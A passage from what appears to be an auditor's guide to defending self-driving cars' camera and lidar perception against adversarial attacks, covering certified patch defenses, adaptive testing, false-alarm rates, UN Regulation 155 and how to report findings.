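$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d\in D}\,L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attacker's search for the most harmful change *d*. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters, θ, so that even this change does little damage. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, so developers train on examples from a few known attack methods, and the model may learn to resist only those.

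Input filters alter each image before it reaches the model, which stays unchanged. Median blurring replaces every pixel with the median of its neighbors, bit-depth reduction rounds the colors, and randomization resizes the image, pads it or adds noise at random. A diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, can also redraw the image without the attacker's changes.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues compared these defences on the two tasks from their attack tests, which were finding stop signs and estimating the distance to the car ahead. They retrained each sign model on 416 attacked images and each distance model on 9,600 attacked video frames. They used one type of attack for some versions and an equal mixture of four for others. The table gives the average distance error under Auto-PGD, the attack that had worked best on distance, and the share of stop signs found under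 Eykholt and colleagues' sticker method. A negative error means the model estimated that the car ahead was closer than it was.

| Defense | Error within 20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Stop signs found | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 m | 8.49 m | 83.8% | None |
| Median blurring | 25.57 m | 2.20 m | 83.6% | About 20 ms |
| Bit-depth reduction | 28.87 m | 0.94 m | 83.8% | About 20 ms |
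| Randomization | 5.04 m | −21.25 m | 81.3% | About 20 ms |
| Diffusion model | 4.98 m | −3.77 m | 90.0% | 1–2 seconds |
| Training on a mixture | 5.84 m | 1.47 m | 89.0% | None |

Randomization appears to work very well at close range, but it makes distant cars seem more than 20 meters too close. The filter itself causes this error. On images containing only random noise, the undefended model was off by 0.14 meters at 60 to 80 meters, and randomization changed the error to −24.18 meters. Training on a mixture was worse, with an error of −43.04 meters on noisy images at that distance. A car with either defense might brake for traffic far ahead when nobody is attacking it.

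Defences against one attack also gave little protection against some others. Median blurring raised the share of signs found in noisy images from 63% to 90% but did nothing against the sticker method. A model trained only on sticker examples found 54.5% of the signs in noisy images, fewer than before the training. The diffusion model had the most even results across attacks, but a car at 25 mph travels 11 to 22 meters in the time the model takes to clean one image.

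Chen and colleagues consider adversarial training the most practical of these methods, which is reasonable because it adds no delay. But they do not describe recalculating any attack against the defended models. Their results therefore show how well each defence handles attacks designed for the undefended model, which is a much easier test.

### Guarantees against patches of limited size

Some defenses come with a mathematical proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the result. PatchCleanser, published in 2022, provides such a proof for image classifiers by covering parts of the picture. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied it to pictures of German road signs. They used 36 overlapping square masks, arranged so that any square patch covering up to 2.4% of the picture lies completely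 under at least one of them.

Suppose the model reads a clean sign correctly under every single mask and every pair of masks, and an attacker then adds a patch. The mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, and adding any second mask does not change it. Under a different first mask, the patch may still produce a wrong label, but one of the second masks will cover the patch and restore the correct label. If the 36 single-mask labels disagree, the software accepts a minority label only if it stays the same under every second mask, and otherwise keeps the majority label. This test always accepts the correct label and rejects wrong ones, so the software outputs the correct label wherever the patch is and whatever it looks like.

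The proof covers a picture only if the model passes all the checks, of which there are

$$\frac{36\times 37}{2}=666$$

With an ordinary classifier, the defense certified 4.8% of the sign pictures. A mask over the center of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so a 30 sign looks like an 80. Saxena and colleagues then trained the model on signs covered by pairs of masks, placed more often near the center, which raised the certified share to 60.0%. Without an attack, accuracy fell from 99.2% for the undefended, normally trained model to 93.7% with the new training and the defense.

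The defended model read 85.7% of the signs correctly when the researchers added patches calculated against the undefended model. An attacker who knows the defense might do better, but the proof shows that no patch within the allowed size can reduce accuracy on these pictures below 60.0%. Accuracy against the best possible attacker therefore lies between 60.0% and 85.7%, and an auditor should rely on the lower figure.

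This kind of evidence is strong but covers only a narrow threat. It doesn't apply to a poster over the whole sign or to two separate stickers, both of which Eykholt and colleagues used. The test pictures already showed just the sign, and all the patches were digital. One picture can also require 666 runs of the model, which would take two thirds of a second per sign if each run took one millisecond. *CertMask* (2025) reports that the computation needed for certification grows only linearly, so the amount required may fall.

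PatchCleanser's certificate comes from checking a clean picture whose correct label the tester knows, but a moving car has neither a clean picture nor a known label. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defense that can certify recovery for pictures that already contain a patch. Model errors also limit what testers can certify. In an example from *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025), a model read a 50 km/h sign correctly but read some altered copies as 100 km/h, so the existing guarantees did not cover the sign.

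Object detectors are harder to protect because they have to find the sign first. In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) divided each image along 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines, one line at a time. They hid each side in turn and ran the detector on the other. Some of these 120 partial images exclude the patch but still show most of the object. The software adds what it finds in the partial images to its normal detections, and removes duplicates in a way that an attacker cannot use to delete the object.

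On KITTI, a collection of driving images, the guarantee against one patch covering 1% of the image held for 82.3% of objects when the patch was far from the object, 48.9% when it was close and 10.3% when it could be on the object. The 10.3% figure matters most for altered signs, because attackers put stickers on the sign itself. Xiang and colleagues counted an object as found if the detector located any part of it. Normal detection performance fell by only 0.3 percentage points. With fewer lines, smaller images and eight graphics processors, their fastest version handled a frame in 40 milliseconds. The guarantee does not cover attacks that make the detector report objects that aren't there.

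### Checks and rules outside the model

A consistency check compares a reading with something it should agree with, such as the previous frame, another camera or the map. The AD² detector by Sahu and colleagues compares three overlapping camera views with one another and with the views from a moment earlier. It labels the current images as clean or as showing one of three attacks: blur, coloured stripes or digitally added false objects. The researchers trained it on one simulated route and tested it on another, where it labelled all 4,450 samples correctly, including 1,780 clean ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds for each.

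The detector had learned from examples of the same three attacks it was tested on, which makes its perfect score less reassuring. Two other methods, which look for images that differ from clean ones, found every blurred sample and none of those with false objects. AD² might do better on a type of attack it has never seen, but Sahu and colleagues did not test that, nor did they test an attacker who knows the detector. They argue that such an attacker would need impractically precise sound or interference, which is plausible for the blur and the stripes. Their argument doesn't apply to the false objects, because that attack already assumes control over individual pixels.

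A defence that compares different kinds of sensor is harder to fool but can be slower. Shen and colleagues describe a 2021 defence by Liu and colleagues that checks lidar detections against those from a pair of cameras. It remained effective when the researchers attacked the lidar and cameras at once, but it couldn't process data as fast as the sensors delivered it.

A check against the map needs little computing, and it defeated the only attack that had otherwise worked in Shen and colleagues' stop sign simulations. It doesn't cover temporary signs or cases where the attacker has falsified the car's position.

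Another check tests whether a detected car blocks laser pulses as a real one would. A lidar should record nothing inside or behind a real car, but a sparse false car leaves gaps through which the sensor still detects the road. Sun and colleagues used this check in 2020, and Shen and colleagues rate the added computing time as negligible. It can't catch an attack that uses a real object, because that object obeys the same physics as any other.

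Rules can also overrule the model's output, as they did with the steering attacks in CARLA. When Sahu and colleagues added strong false objects to every camera frame, Interfuser, which has a rule-based safety controller, scored 50 out of 100 and Transfuser scored 5.4. A rule usually takes almost no time to compute, but it can make the driving worse, since Interfuser also stopped unnecessarily when nobody attacked it. Zhang and colleagues find that defenses in the control software work best against large or persistent errors. An attacker can therefore try to stay just inside the limits, for example by moving the car sideways less than the rule allows.

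### Attackers who know the defense

An attack designed for an undefended model is, in effect, a transfer attack when someone tries it on the defended one. It may fail simply because the model has changed. An adaptive attack includes the defense in its calculation. If a detector gives each image an alarm score *A* and raises the alarm above a threshold τ, the attacker solves

$$\max_{d\in D}\;L\big(f(x+d),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A(x+d)\le\tau$$

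Suppose the strongest pattern makes a car misjudge a distance by 30 meters and always triggers the alarm, while a weaker one causes an error of 10 meters and never triggers it. A test with only the first pattern gives a detection rate of 100%, but the attacker will choose the second if 10 meters is enough for a crash. Random filters have a similar weakness, because the attacker can average over the random changes as they do over distances and angles.

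A real attacker may not know the defence at first, but suppliers, former employees and anyone who buys a used car can learn about it, and the developer cannot easily replace it across a fleet. *DetectorGuard* (2021), an earlier defence by two of the ObjectSeeker researchers, therefore makes its guarantee hold even against an attacker with full access to the defence.

Pulse fingerprinting in lidars failed this kind of test. In the road experiments described earlier, it withstood most of the ordinary flooding. It did not withstand the version that Sato and colleagues adapted to the lidar's scanning, at least when the pedestrian was more than 30 meters away. A tester who tried only the ordinary attack would have reported that the protection worked.

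In 2020, Sun and colleagues designed attacks specifically to defeat the gap check for lidar and a related defense, and both defenses withstood them. But Sato and colleagues later added about 30 times as many false points to the same lidar model's scan as Sun's attacker could. A dense false car leaves fewer gaps, so the 2020 result is good evidence only that the check works against the weaker attacker. An auditor should repeat the test with current equipment before relying on the result.

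Of the eight defense papers in the survey by Shen and colleagues, only three included any test with adaptive attacks, and one of those just tried existing attacks on the new defense. Defenses have become much more varied since then, and guarantees now cover every attacker within a stated limit. It is less clear whether testing has improved. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Sahu and colleagues report an adaptive attack, and Zhang and colleagues do not give a share comparable to three in eight.

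### How often a good detector is wrong

A detector that watches every frame has many chances to be wrong. At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour. If the detector raises a false alarm once in 100,000 clean frames, the average time between false alarms is

$$\frac{100{,}000}{36{,}000}\approx 2.8\ \text{hours}$$

In a 12-hour day of driving, a taxi would have about four false alarms, and a fleet of 1,000 would have more than 4,000. If a real attack happened once in 100,000 hours of driving and the detector never missed one, it would still raise 36,000 false alarms for each real attack.

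Published results fall far short of showing that detectors reach even this rate. AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, which puts the 95% upper bound on its false alarm rate at about one in 600, or one alarm a minute at 10 frames a second. CyberDet, the most accurate of the older detectors that Sahu and colleagues tried, mislabelled 2.5% of the clean samples, which would mean an alarm every four seconds. In the comparison by Xiang and colleagues, DetectorGuard's false alert rates ranged from 1.4% to 5.2% on two collections of everyday photographs. To support a claim of one in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 independent clean frames without a false alarm. That would take at least eight hours of driving, and in practice far more, because neighbouring frames are too alike to count as independent.

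Developers can set a detector to raise the alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row. If errors were independent, requiring two would increase the time between false alarms from 2.8 hours to more than 30 years. But if glare causes an error in one frame, it will probably cause one in the next. If half of all false alarms last for a second frame, the interval only doubles to 5.6 hours. Waiting also delays the response and helps an attacker who keeps each disturbance short. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that switches a projected image on and off in short bursts to get past detectors of this kind.

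### What the car should do after an alarm

Since most alarms will be false, the car needs a response that is safe to use several times a day. The response also gives an attacker a new target, because someone who can set off the alarm at will can trigger the response without fooling the driving software.

| Response | Where it helps | Cost of a false alarm | How an attacker could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
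| Slow down | Objects that the car notices late | Delay, and danger from faster traffic behind | Hold up traffic, or cause a collision from behind |
| Stop | Errors that would get worse if the car kept driving | A blocked lane and a delayed passenger | Trap a passenger or block a junction |
| Rely on other sensors | A false signal in one sensor | Loss of a sensor that was working | Discredit the sensor that is right, then deceive the others |
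| Call remote support | Scenes that a person can judge at a glance | Staff time and waiting | Overload the support center |

Slowing down is often the best first step in a city. With the braking assumptions used earlier, a car needs 16 meters to stop from 25 mph but about 7 from 15 mph, so at the lower speed it could stop before hitting an object it detected 10 meters away. On a freeway, a sudden drop in speed may be more dangerous than the suspected attack.

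Stopping makes sense if the car can no longer determine where it is or what is in front of it. It should look for a safe place first, because a car stopped in its lane can be hit from behind, and people have already used stopped robotaxis to trap passengers. Sahu and colleagues propose switching control to a backup controller with prepared actions such as parking safely, but they left this for future work.

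Relying on other sensors keeps the car moving, and a false alarm does little harm as long as those sensors can supply the needed information. But lidar cannot read a speed limit or detect the color of a traffic light. The car should stop relying on the suspect sensor only for the information in doubt, and start using it again gradually, so that an attacker gains little by disturbing it for a second.

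Remote staff would immediately recognize a stop sign with stickers on it. They would be much less useful if the attack had altered the camera image itself, because they would see the same false picture. If each of 1,000 moving taxis called them about a false alarm every 2.8 hours, they would receive about 360 calls an hour, enough to occupy six employees full-time at one minute per call. The operator should therefore reserve calls for alarms that persist after the car has slowed down and compared its sensors.

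The right order of responses depends on the road, so the auditor should set off the alarm in several places and judge how the car drives afterwards. The tests should include repeated alarms, since a car that responds sensibly to one may still stop permanently after the tenth.

### Questions that separate a tested defense from a claimed one

1. **What exactly does the defense cover?** A useful answer gives the sensor, the type of error and the size, number and position of the patches. "Protects against adversarial attacks" is not an answer.
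2. **Did the testers design attacks against this defense?** They should have had its code and settings, and at least as much time as the threat model gives the attacker.
3. **Did the same attack work with the defense switched off?** If it didn't, its failure says nothing about the defense.
4. **How does the car drive with the defense on and no attack?** The developer should have results for distant objects, bad weather and ordinary dirty signs as well as an overall average.
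5. **How much clean driving supports the false-alarm rate?** A percentage from a few thousand images is not enough for software that checks 36,000 frames an hour.
6. **Did the defense run on the car's own computer?** It has to keep up with the sensors while all the other driving software is running.
7. **What happened when testers set off the alarm on purpose?** Without such a test, nobody knows whether the response is safer than the attack.
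8. **What has changed since the test?** A new model, a cheaper sensor or a stronger published attack can each make an old result worthless.

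## Official cybersecurity approvals and the handling of findings

Before a manufacturer can sell a new car in the European Union, an authority has to approve the car's protection against attack. That approval rests largely on the manufacturer's own risk assessment and tests, and the authority might never test the car with an altered sign or a false lidar signal. A security auditor should therefore find out what the authority checked before relying on its approval.

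### What UN Regulation 155 requires

The most widely used law is UN Regulation 155, which took effect in January 2021. Every new vehicle in the EU has had to comply since July 2024, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the vehicle security company VicOne. Great Britain began requiring compliance in June 2026, but only for new vehicle types. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its security management and a separate approval for each vehicle type.

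The certificate covers the company's processes and responsibilities for dealing with cyber risks. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), calls these a cyber security management system. The manufacturer has to show how it finds and rates risks, tests its vehicles, manages its suppliers and watches for attacks on cars already in use. These duties continue after production ends, until no car of that type is still running. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can inspect the company at any time and withdraw the certificate.

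To get a vehicle type approved, the manufacturer must complete an "exhaustive risk assessment," protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies, and test whether the protections work. The approval authority, or a testing organization acting for it, first checks the documents and then tests a vehicle to verify that the manufacturer has installed the protections it documented. It can run these tests alone or with the manufacturer. It tests only a sample, chosen mainly from the risks that the manufacturer's assessment rated high.

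Under that sampling rule, the manufacturer's mistakes affect what the authority tests. If the manufacturer underrates the risk from altered signs, which is easy to do, the authority is less likely to test for them. The regulation also doesn't specify a minimum number of tests, how strong the attacker should be, or a maximum success rate for attacks. An authority could comply by checking that a car rejects false updates and blocks intruders from its internal network, without testing its cameras.

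The legal definition of "vehicle type" leaves another gap. Vehicles belong to the same type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential security features of their electronics and external connections. The definition does not mention the driving model, so a developer could retrain the model without creating a new type. The developer must notify the authority of any change that affects the car's cybersecurity performance, but it may not know whether retraining had that effect without repeating the attack tests.

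After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars continually, including through their logs, and report to the authority at least once a year. The report covers new attacks and confirms that the protections still work. If the authority finds the report or the response inadequate, it can withdraw the manufacturer's certificate. Manufacturers must deal with serious weaknesses within a "reasonable timeframe," but the regulation does not specify a number of days. It also does not require them to publish their reports.

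### Whether the law covers altered signs

Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Most concern servers, communications, updates, connected devices and stolen data. Three entries come closer to the attacks on perception and positioning:

| Threat in the annex | Protection the annex assigns to it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed messages, including satellite navigation | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | Most civilian satellite signals carry no proof of origin |
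| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Secure the systems that allow remote access | A laser aimed at a lidar doesn't use remote access |
| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Prevent and detect unauthorized access | The attacker may never touch the car |

The annex's example for the last entry is a magnet that disturbs a sensor on the gearbox. The regulation does not mention machine learning, cameras or lidar, and none of its examples is an altered road sign. Its most useful suggestion for perception, listed under falsified driving data, is to compare information from different sources.

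A manufacturer can't ignore a risk just because the annex omits it, since the risk assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk." If a listed protection is insufficient, the manufacturer must find a better one. Researchers have published attacks on road signs since 2017, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that such attacks are irrelevant to a driverless taxi. It might still point out that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components," and that a sticker on a sign damages no component. A broader reading that includes such stickers is more convincing, because the attacker chooses the sticker to make an electronic system err. The wording leaves room for dispute, so an auditor should check in the risk assessment which reading the manufacturer adopted.

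Countries could settle the question by adding an example to the annex, and they have made a similar change before. GlobalAutoRegs (2023), a website that tracks vehicle rules, records an April 2023 proposal to improve the examples of spoofing. All 35 countries present voted for it that June, and it took effect in January 2024.

The proposals from spring 2026 address other gaps. The regulation requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but a robotaxi operator may be a customer rather than a supplier, and an intruder in the operator's systems could send unauthorized requests to the cars. The UK proposed covering this risk in the annex, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Germany asked how post-production duties could work if a manufacturer shut down while its cars were still on the road.

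### The rules in late 2026

Regulation 155 applies to cars with and without drivers. Governments are also writing rules specifically for automated driving, and some have separate rules on cybersecurity or foreign software.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | How it works | Attacks on perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Not yet in force | Authority approves each vehicle type | Cybersecurity follows Regulation 155 |
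| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Authority approves the driving system | Valet-parking collision tests use ordinary objects |
| US cybersecurity guidance | Published in 2022, not binding | Manufacturer decides what to adopt | Mentions altered signs and sensor spoofing |
| US connected-vehicle rule | In force since March 2025 | Bans certain Chinese and Russian technology | None |
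| China's GB 44495-2024 | Applies to new types since January 2026, to older ones from January 2028 | Sets technical requirements and test methods | Mainly covers connections, updates and data |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since May 2024, full scheme planned for late 2027 | Government authorizes self-driving vehicles | Depends on detailed rules |

The UN's vehicle forum has approved rules for driverless vehicles, but part of them is not yet legally adopted. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the forum had adopted the rules. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the forum approved two texts: a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own laws, and Regulation 185, under which participating countries would recognize each other's approvals. In a notice of July 30,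 the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185. It will count as adopted only if no more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

Both texts require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. The co-chair of the group that drafted the texts said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The international motoring federation welcomed the rules but said they should not count as a "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

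These safety rules might still cover attacks that Regulation 155 refers to only indirectly. According to AUTOCRYPT, the rules require a car to be at least as safe as a competent human driver and to prevent injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A competent driver recognizes a stop sign with two stickers on it, so an authority could ask for evidence about altered signs in the safety case, even if the manufacturer had left them out of its cybersecurity assessment.

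The EU already approves fully automated vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), but only up to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift this limit, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The amendment describes collision tests in detail. In one, testers put the smallest person or object the car can detect in up to eight places, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. The authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios from the system's operating conditions, so it could request a test with a deceptive object, though the amendment doesn't require one.

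In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards, none of which covers cybersecurity. The country does not officially recognize UN type approvals, as Automotive World's *Does the US approach to cyber security make WP.29 redundant* notes, but the global technical regulation also permits self-certification. In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft to help decide the American position. In its voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance, the agency asks manufacturers to consider false satellite signals, altered road signs, interference with lidar and radar, and inputs that make machine learning report false objects. The guidance is more specific about these attacks than the binding UN regulation.

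The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule bans automated driving and communication software with a sufficient link to China or Russia from model year 2027, and certain communication hardware from model year 2030. This may keep out a hostile supplier, but a model developed entirely in the United States can still misread a sign.

China's mandatory standard goes further than Regulation 155 in prescribing how to test a vehicle's defenses, mostly those against intrusions. China is also preparing a national rule on automated driving, and its representative told the UN working group that this rule builds on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The detailed rules will determine how much attack testing this requires.

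### Voluntary standards

Auditors often use voluntary standards to cover what the laws leave open. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a web page by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, notes that Regulation 155 closely matches ISO/SAE 21434. ISO/PAS 5112, published in 2022, explains how to audit a company's work under that standard, including how to plan the audit and what competence auditors need. This guidance helps a process auditor ask better questions but contains no attack tests for a driving model.

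ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and mainly addresses unintentional error. It applies to the whole life of an AI component, including its training data, testing and monitoring, and is useful for checking how a developer found the limits of a detector. Both documents are "publicly available specifications," a provisional kind of ISO publication, so an audit contract should state which edition it uses.

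UL 4600, first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address but doesn't prescribe a pass mark for driving tests. An auditor can use it to ask what evidence supports the claim that the car handles altered signs, and what would prove the claim wrong.

### What a certificate shows

A certificate under Regulation 155 is good evidence that a manufacturer has a working process for managing cyber risks. Type approval also means that the authority checked the documents and found protections on a sampled vehicle. Neither shows that a particular version of the driving model resists a particular attack.

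Suppose two manufacturers consider the threat of altered road signs. One runs 600 test approaches to signs with patterns designed to fool its own detector, and fixes the problems it finds. The other rates the threat as very unlikely, gives a plausible reason and runs no tests. Both could obtain the same certificate, and a customer who saw only the certificates could not tell the two cars apart.

The approval file contains better evidence. It must describe the risks, the protections, the tests and their outcomes. The official approval notice gives the date and number of the test report and comes with an index of the documents, which the regulation says "may be obtained on request." Anyone commissioning an audit should ask for that index first, then ask the manufacturer for the parts about sensors and perception. The manufacturer may reasonably want a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses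 to show whether it tested altered signs, the auditor should treat the car as untested against them.

### Process audits or prescribed attack tests

The best argument for auditing processes is that driving software changes too often for official tests to keep up. A developer that updates its software monthly releases 36 versions during the three years of a certificate. If an authority prescribed ten attacks in six conditions, with 60 runs of each combination, testing one version would take 3,600 runs, or 300 hours on a test track at five minutes per run. Testing all 36 versions would take 10,800 hours for a single car model. A sound internal process can cover every version, including those released after the authority's visit.

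If the authority used a fixed test and published its patterns, developers could also train their models to recognize them. Models trained on one kind of attack can remain weak against others or even get worse. Attackers also improve, as they did with false lidar points after 2020.

A company can follow an excellent process and still test only weak attacks. Process audits also depend heavily on the auditor. Each authority writes its own methods and criteria for Regulation 155, as Italy did in the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). Authorities have to share these criteria, including their minimum performance levels, and can object to each other's. Still, a manufacturer may get its certificate from one authority and its type approval from another. France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed in 2026 that the same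 authority should issue both, so that it assesses the company and the car together. According to an earlier comment, this would cause serious difficulties for manufacturers that use several authorities.

A prescribed test is useful because its result can contradict the manufacturer's claims. It also lets buyers compare cars, provided every authority measures the same thing.

The two approaches work best together. An authority could prescribe the attacker's resources, the number of runs and the measure of success, but let independent testers design the pattern against the current model. The developer would repeat the test in simulation whenever it changed its perception software, and the authority would repeat a few cases on a track without announcing which ones. This would need no change to Regulation 155, because authorities may already set their own minimum performance levels and test risks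 that the manufacturer rated low.

### From a finding to a fix

When testers find a weakness, they must first decide how urgent it is. General scoring systems for software weaknesses are a poor guide to this. The best known, CVSS, scores a weakness partly on whether an attacker works over a network or needs physical access to the vulnerable device, and an altered sign fits neither description well. For a driving system, the rating should depend on what the car does, how many cars share the weakness and how easily other people could copy the attack. A pattern that sends any taxi in the fleet across a junction deserves a response within hours. The operator can often reduce the danger before a fix is ready, for example by keeping its cars away from temporary stop signs.

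The testers then report the finding privately to the developer, with the software version, videos, logs and enough detail to repeat the test. They should agree with the developer on a publication date. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, while the organizers of Pwn2Own give manufacturers 90 days. Retraining and checking a driving model can take longer than correcting a line of code, so it makes sense to set a short deadline for temporary protection and a later one for the permanent fix. Before a commissioned audit starts testing, the contract should set these dates and specify who informs the authorities if the developer disputes the finding.

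Developers have disputed published findings on several grounds, and testers need a different check for each of Tesla's objections to Tencent's tests. If a developer says the test setup was unrealistic, testers can repeat the attack under road conditions. If it says a driver could correct the error, they can measure how much time the driver would have, though a driverless car has no driver to step in. If it says it has already fixed the weakness, they need to retest the fixed version.

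Mobileye told Nassi and colleagues that their projected road signs revealed no vulnerability, because its system had recognized an image of a sign, as designed. That may describe the component fairly, but it leaves open whether a car should obey the image. If a developer replies that its system worked as intended, the auditor should record a design risk and ask who in the company accepts it. Other companies have been more cooperative. Most of those that replied to Sato, Shen and colleagues about the dirty-road attack said they were investigating it.

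Testers should check a developer's fix by repeating the original attack, designing a new one against the changed system and confirming that the car still drives normally. Different people should design the new attack if possible, because the original testers may keep looking for the weakness they already know. The auditor also has to count how many cars have received the fix. In the Jeep case, newly built cars were better protected a year before owners of older cars were offered an update.

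Publishing a flaw lets other developers look for it in their own systems, but a report that includes a working attack pattern also helps attackers. Testers can withhold the pattern and still publish the threat model, the conditions, the success rates and the affected versions. Withholding the car's name is harder because owners need to know whether their car is vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues agreed not to reveal which of their four cars had failed, so owners could not tell. There is little reason to keep a robotaxi's name secret after a fix if the operator can update the fleet overnight.

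Some findings also lead to a recall. In the United States, a manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and repair them free of charge. This duty covers any weakness that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if the manufacturer calls it a "security issue". Under Regulation 155, the manufacturer must include relevant new attacks in its report to the authority, which can require a remedy. The auditor should therefore send findings to the people who decide on defects as well as to the security team.

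### A model finding

A finding should let another team repeat the test and let a manager decide what to do. Its success rate needs a margin of error. If an attack succeeds in a share *p* of *n* independent runs, the Wilson interval gives an approximate 95% range for the true rate:

$$\frac{p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

With 18 successes in 60 runs, *p* is 30% and the range is about 20% to 43%. The following entry uses invented results for an imaginary robotaxi.

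| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Altered temporary stop sign makes the taxi cross the stop line |
| Tested system | Driving software 8.3, map of November 3, standard cameras and lidar |
| Threat model | Outsider with a copy of the detector, three months and access to public land, but no access to the taxi |
| Test conditions | Closed track, dry daylight, about 25 mph, sign missing from the map, starting position varied |
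| Success, defined before testing | Front wheels cross the line before the taxi has stopped |
| Result | 18 of 60 approaches (30%, range 20–43%) |
| Controls | Unaltered sign: 0 of 60. Random pattern: 1 of 60 |
| Consequence | In simulation, a taxi that had missed the sign hit a crossing car in 12 of 200 runs (6%, range 3–10%) |
| Severity | High, because the whole fleet shares the detector and others could copy the pattern |
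| Temporary protection | Operator keeps taxis out of roadworks with temporary stop signs |
| Fix | Version 8.4 slows down at roadworks and compares two cameras before ruling out a stop sign |
| Retest | Original pattern: 0 of 60. New pattern designed against 8.4: 4 of 60 (7%, range 3–16%) |
| Remaining risk | The new pattern still works sometimes. Night, rain and other signs are untested |
| Decision | Restriction stays in place. Named safety manager reviews it after the next retest |

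The controls make it unlikely that an ordinary detection failure or the mere presence of a pattern explains the result. If a crossing car is present, roughly 1.8% of approaches to the altered sign would end in a collision (the two rates multiplied, 30% of 6%). This estimate assumes the simulator represents crossing traffic well, so the entry keeps the track and simulated results separate.

The restriction stays in place because the new pattern still sent the taxi over the line four times in the retest. A report that gave only the result for the original pattern would have shown no failures in 60 runs, and a manager might have reopened the roadworks to the fleet.
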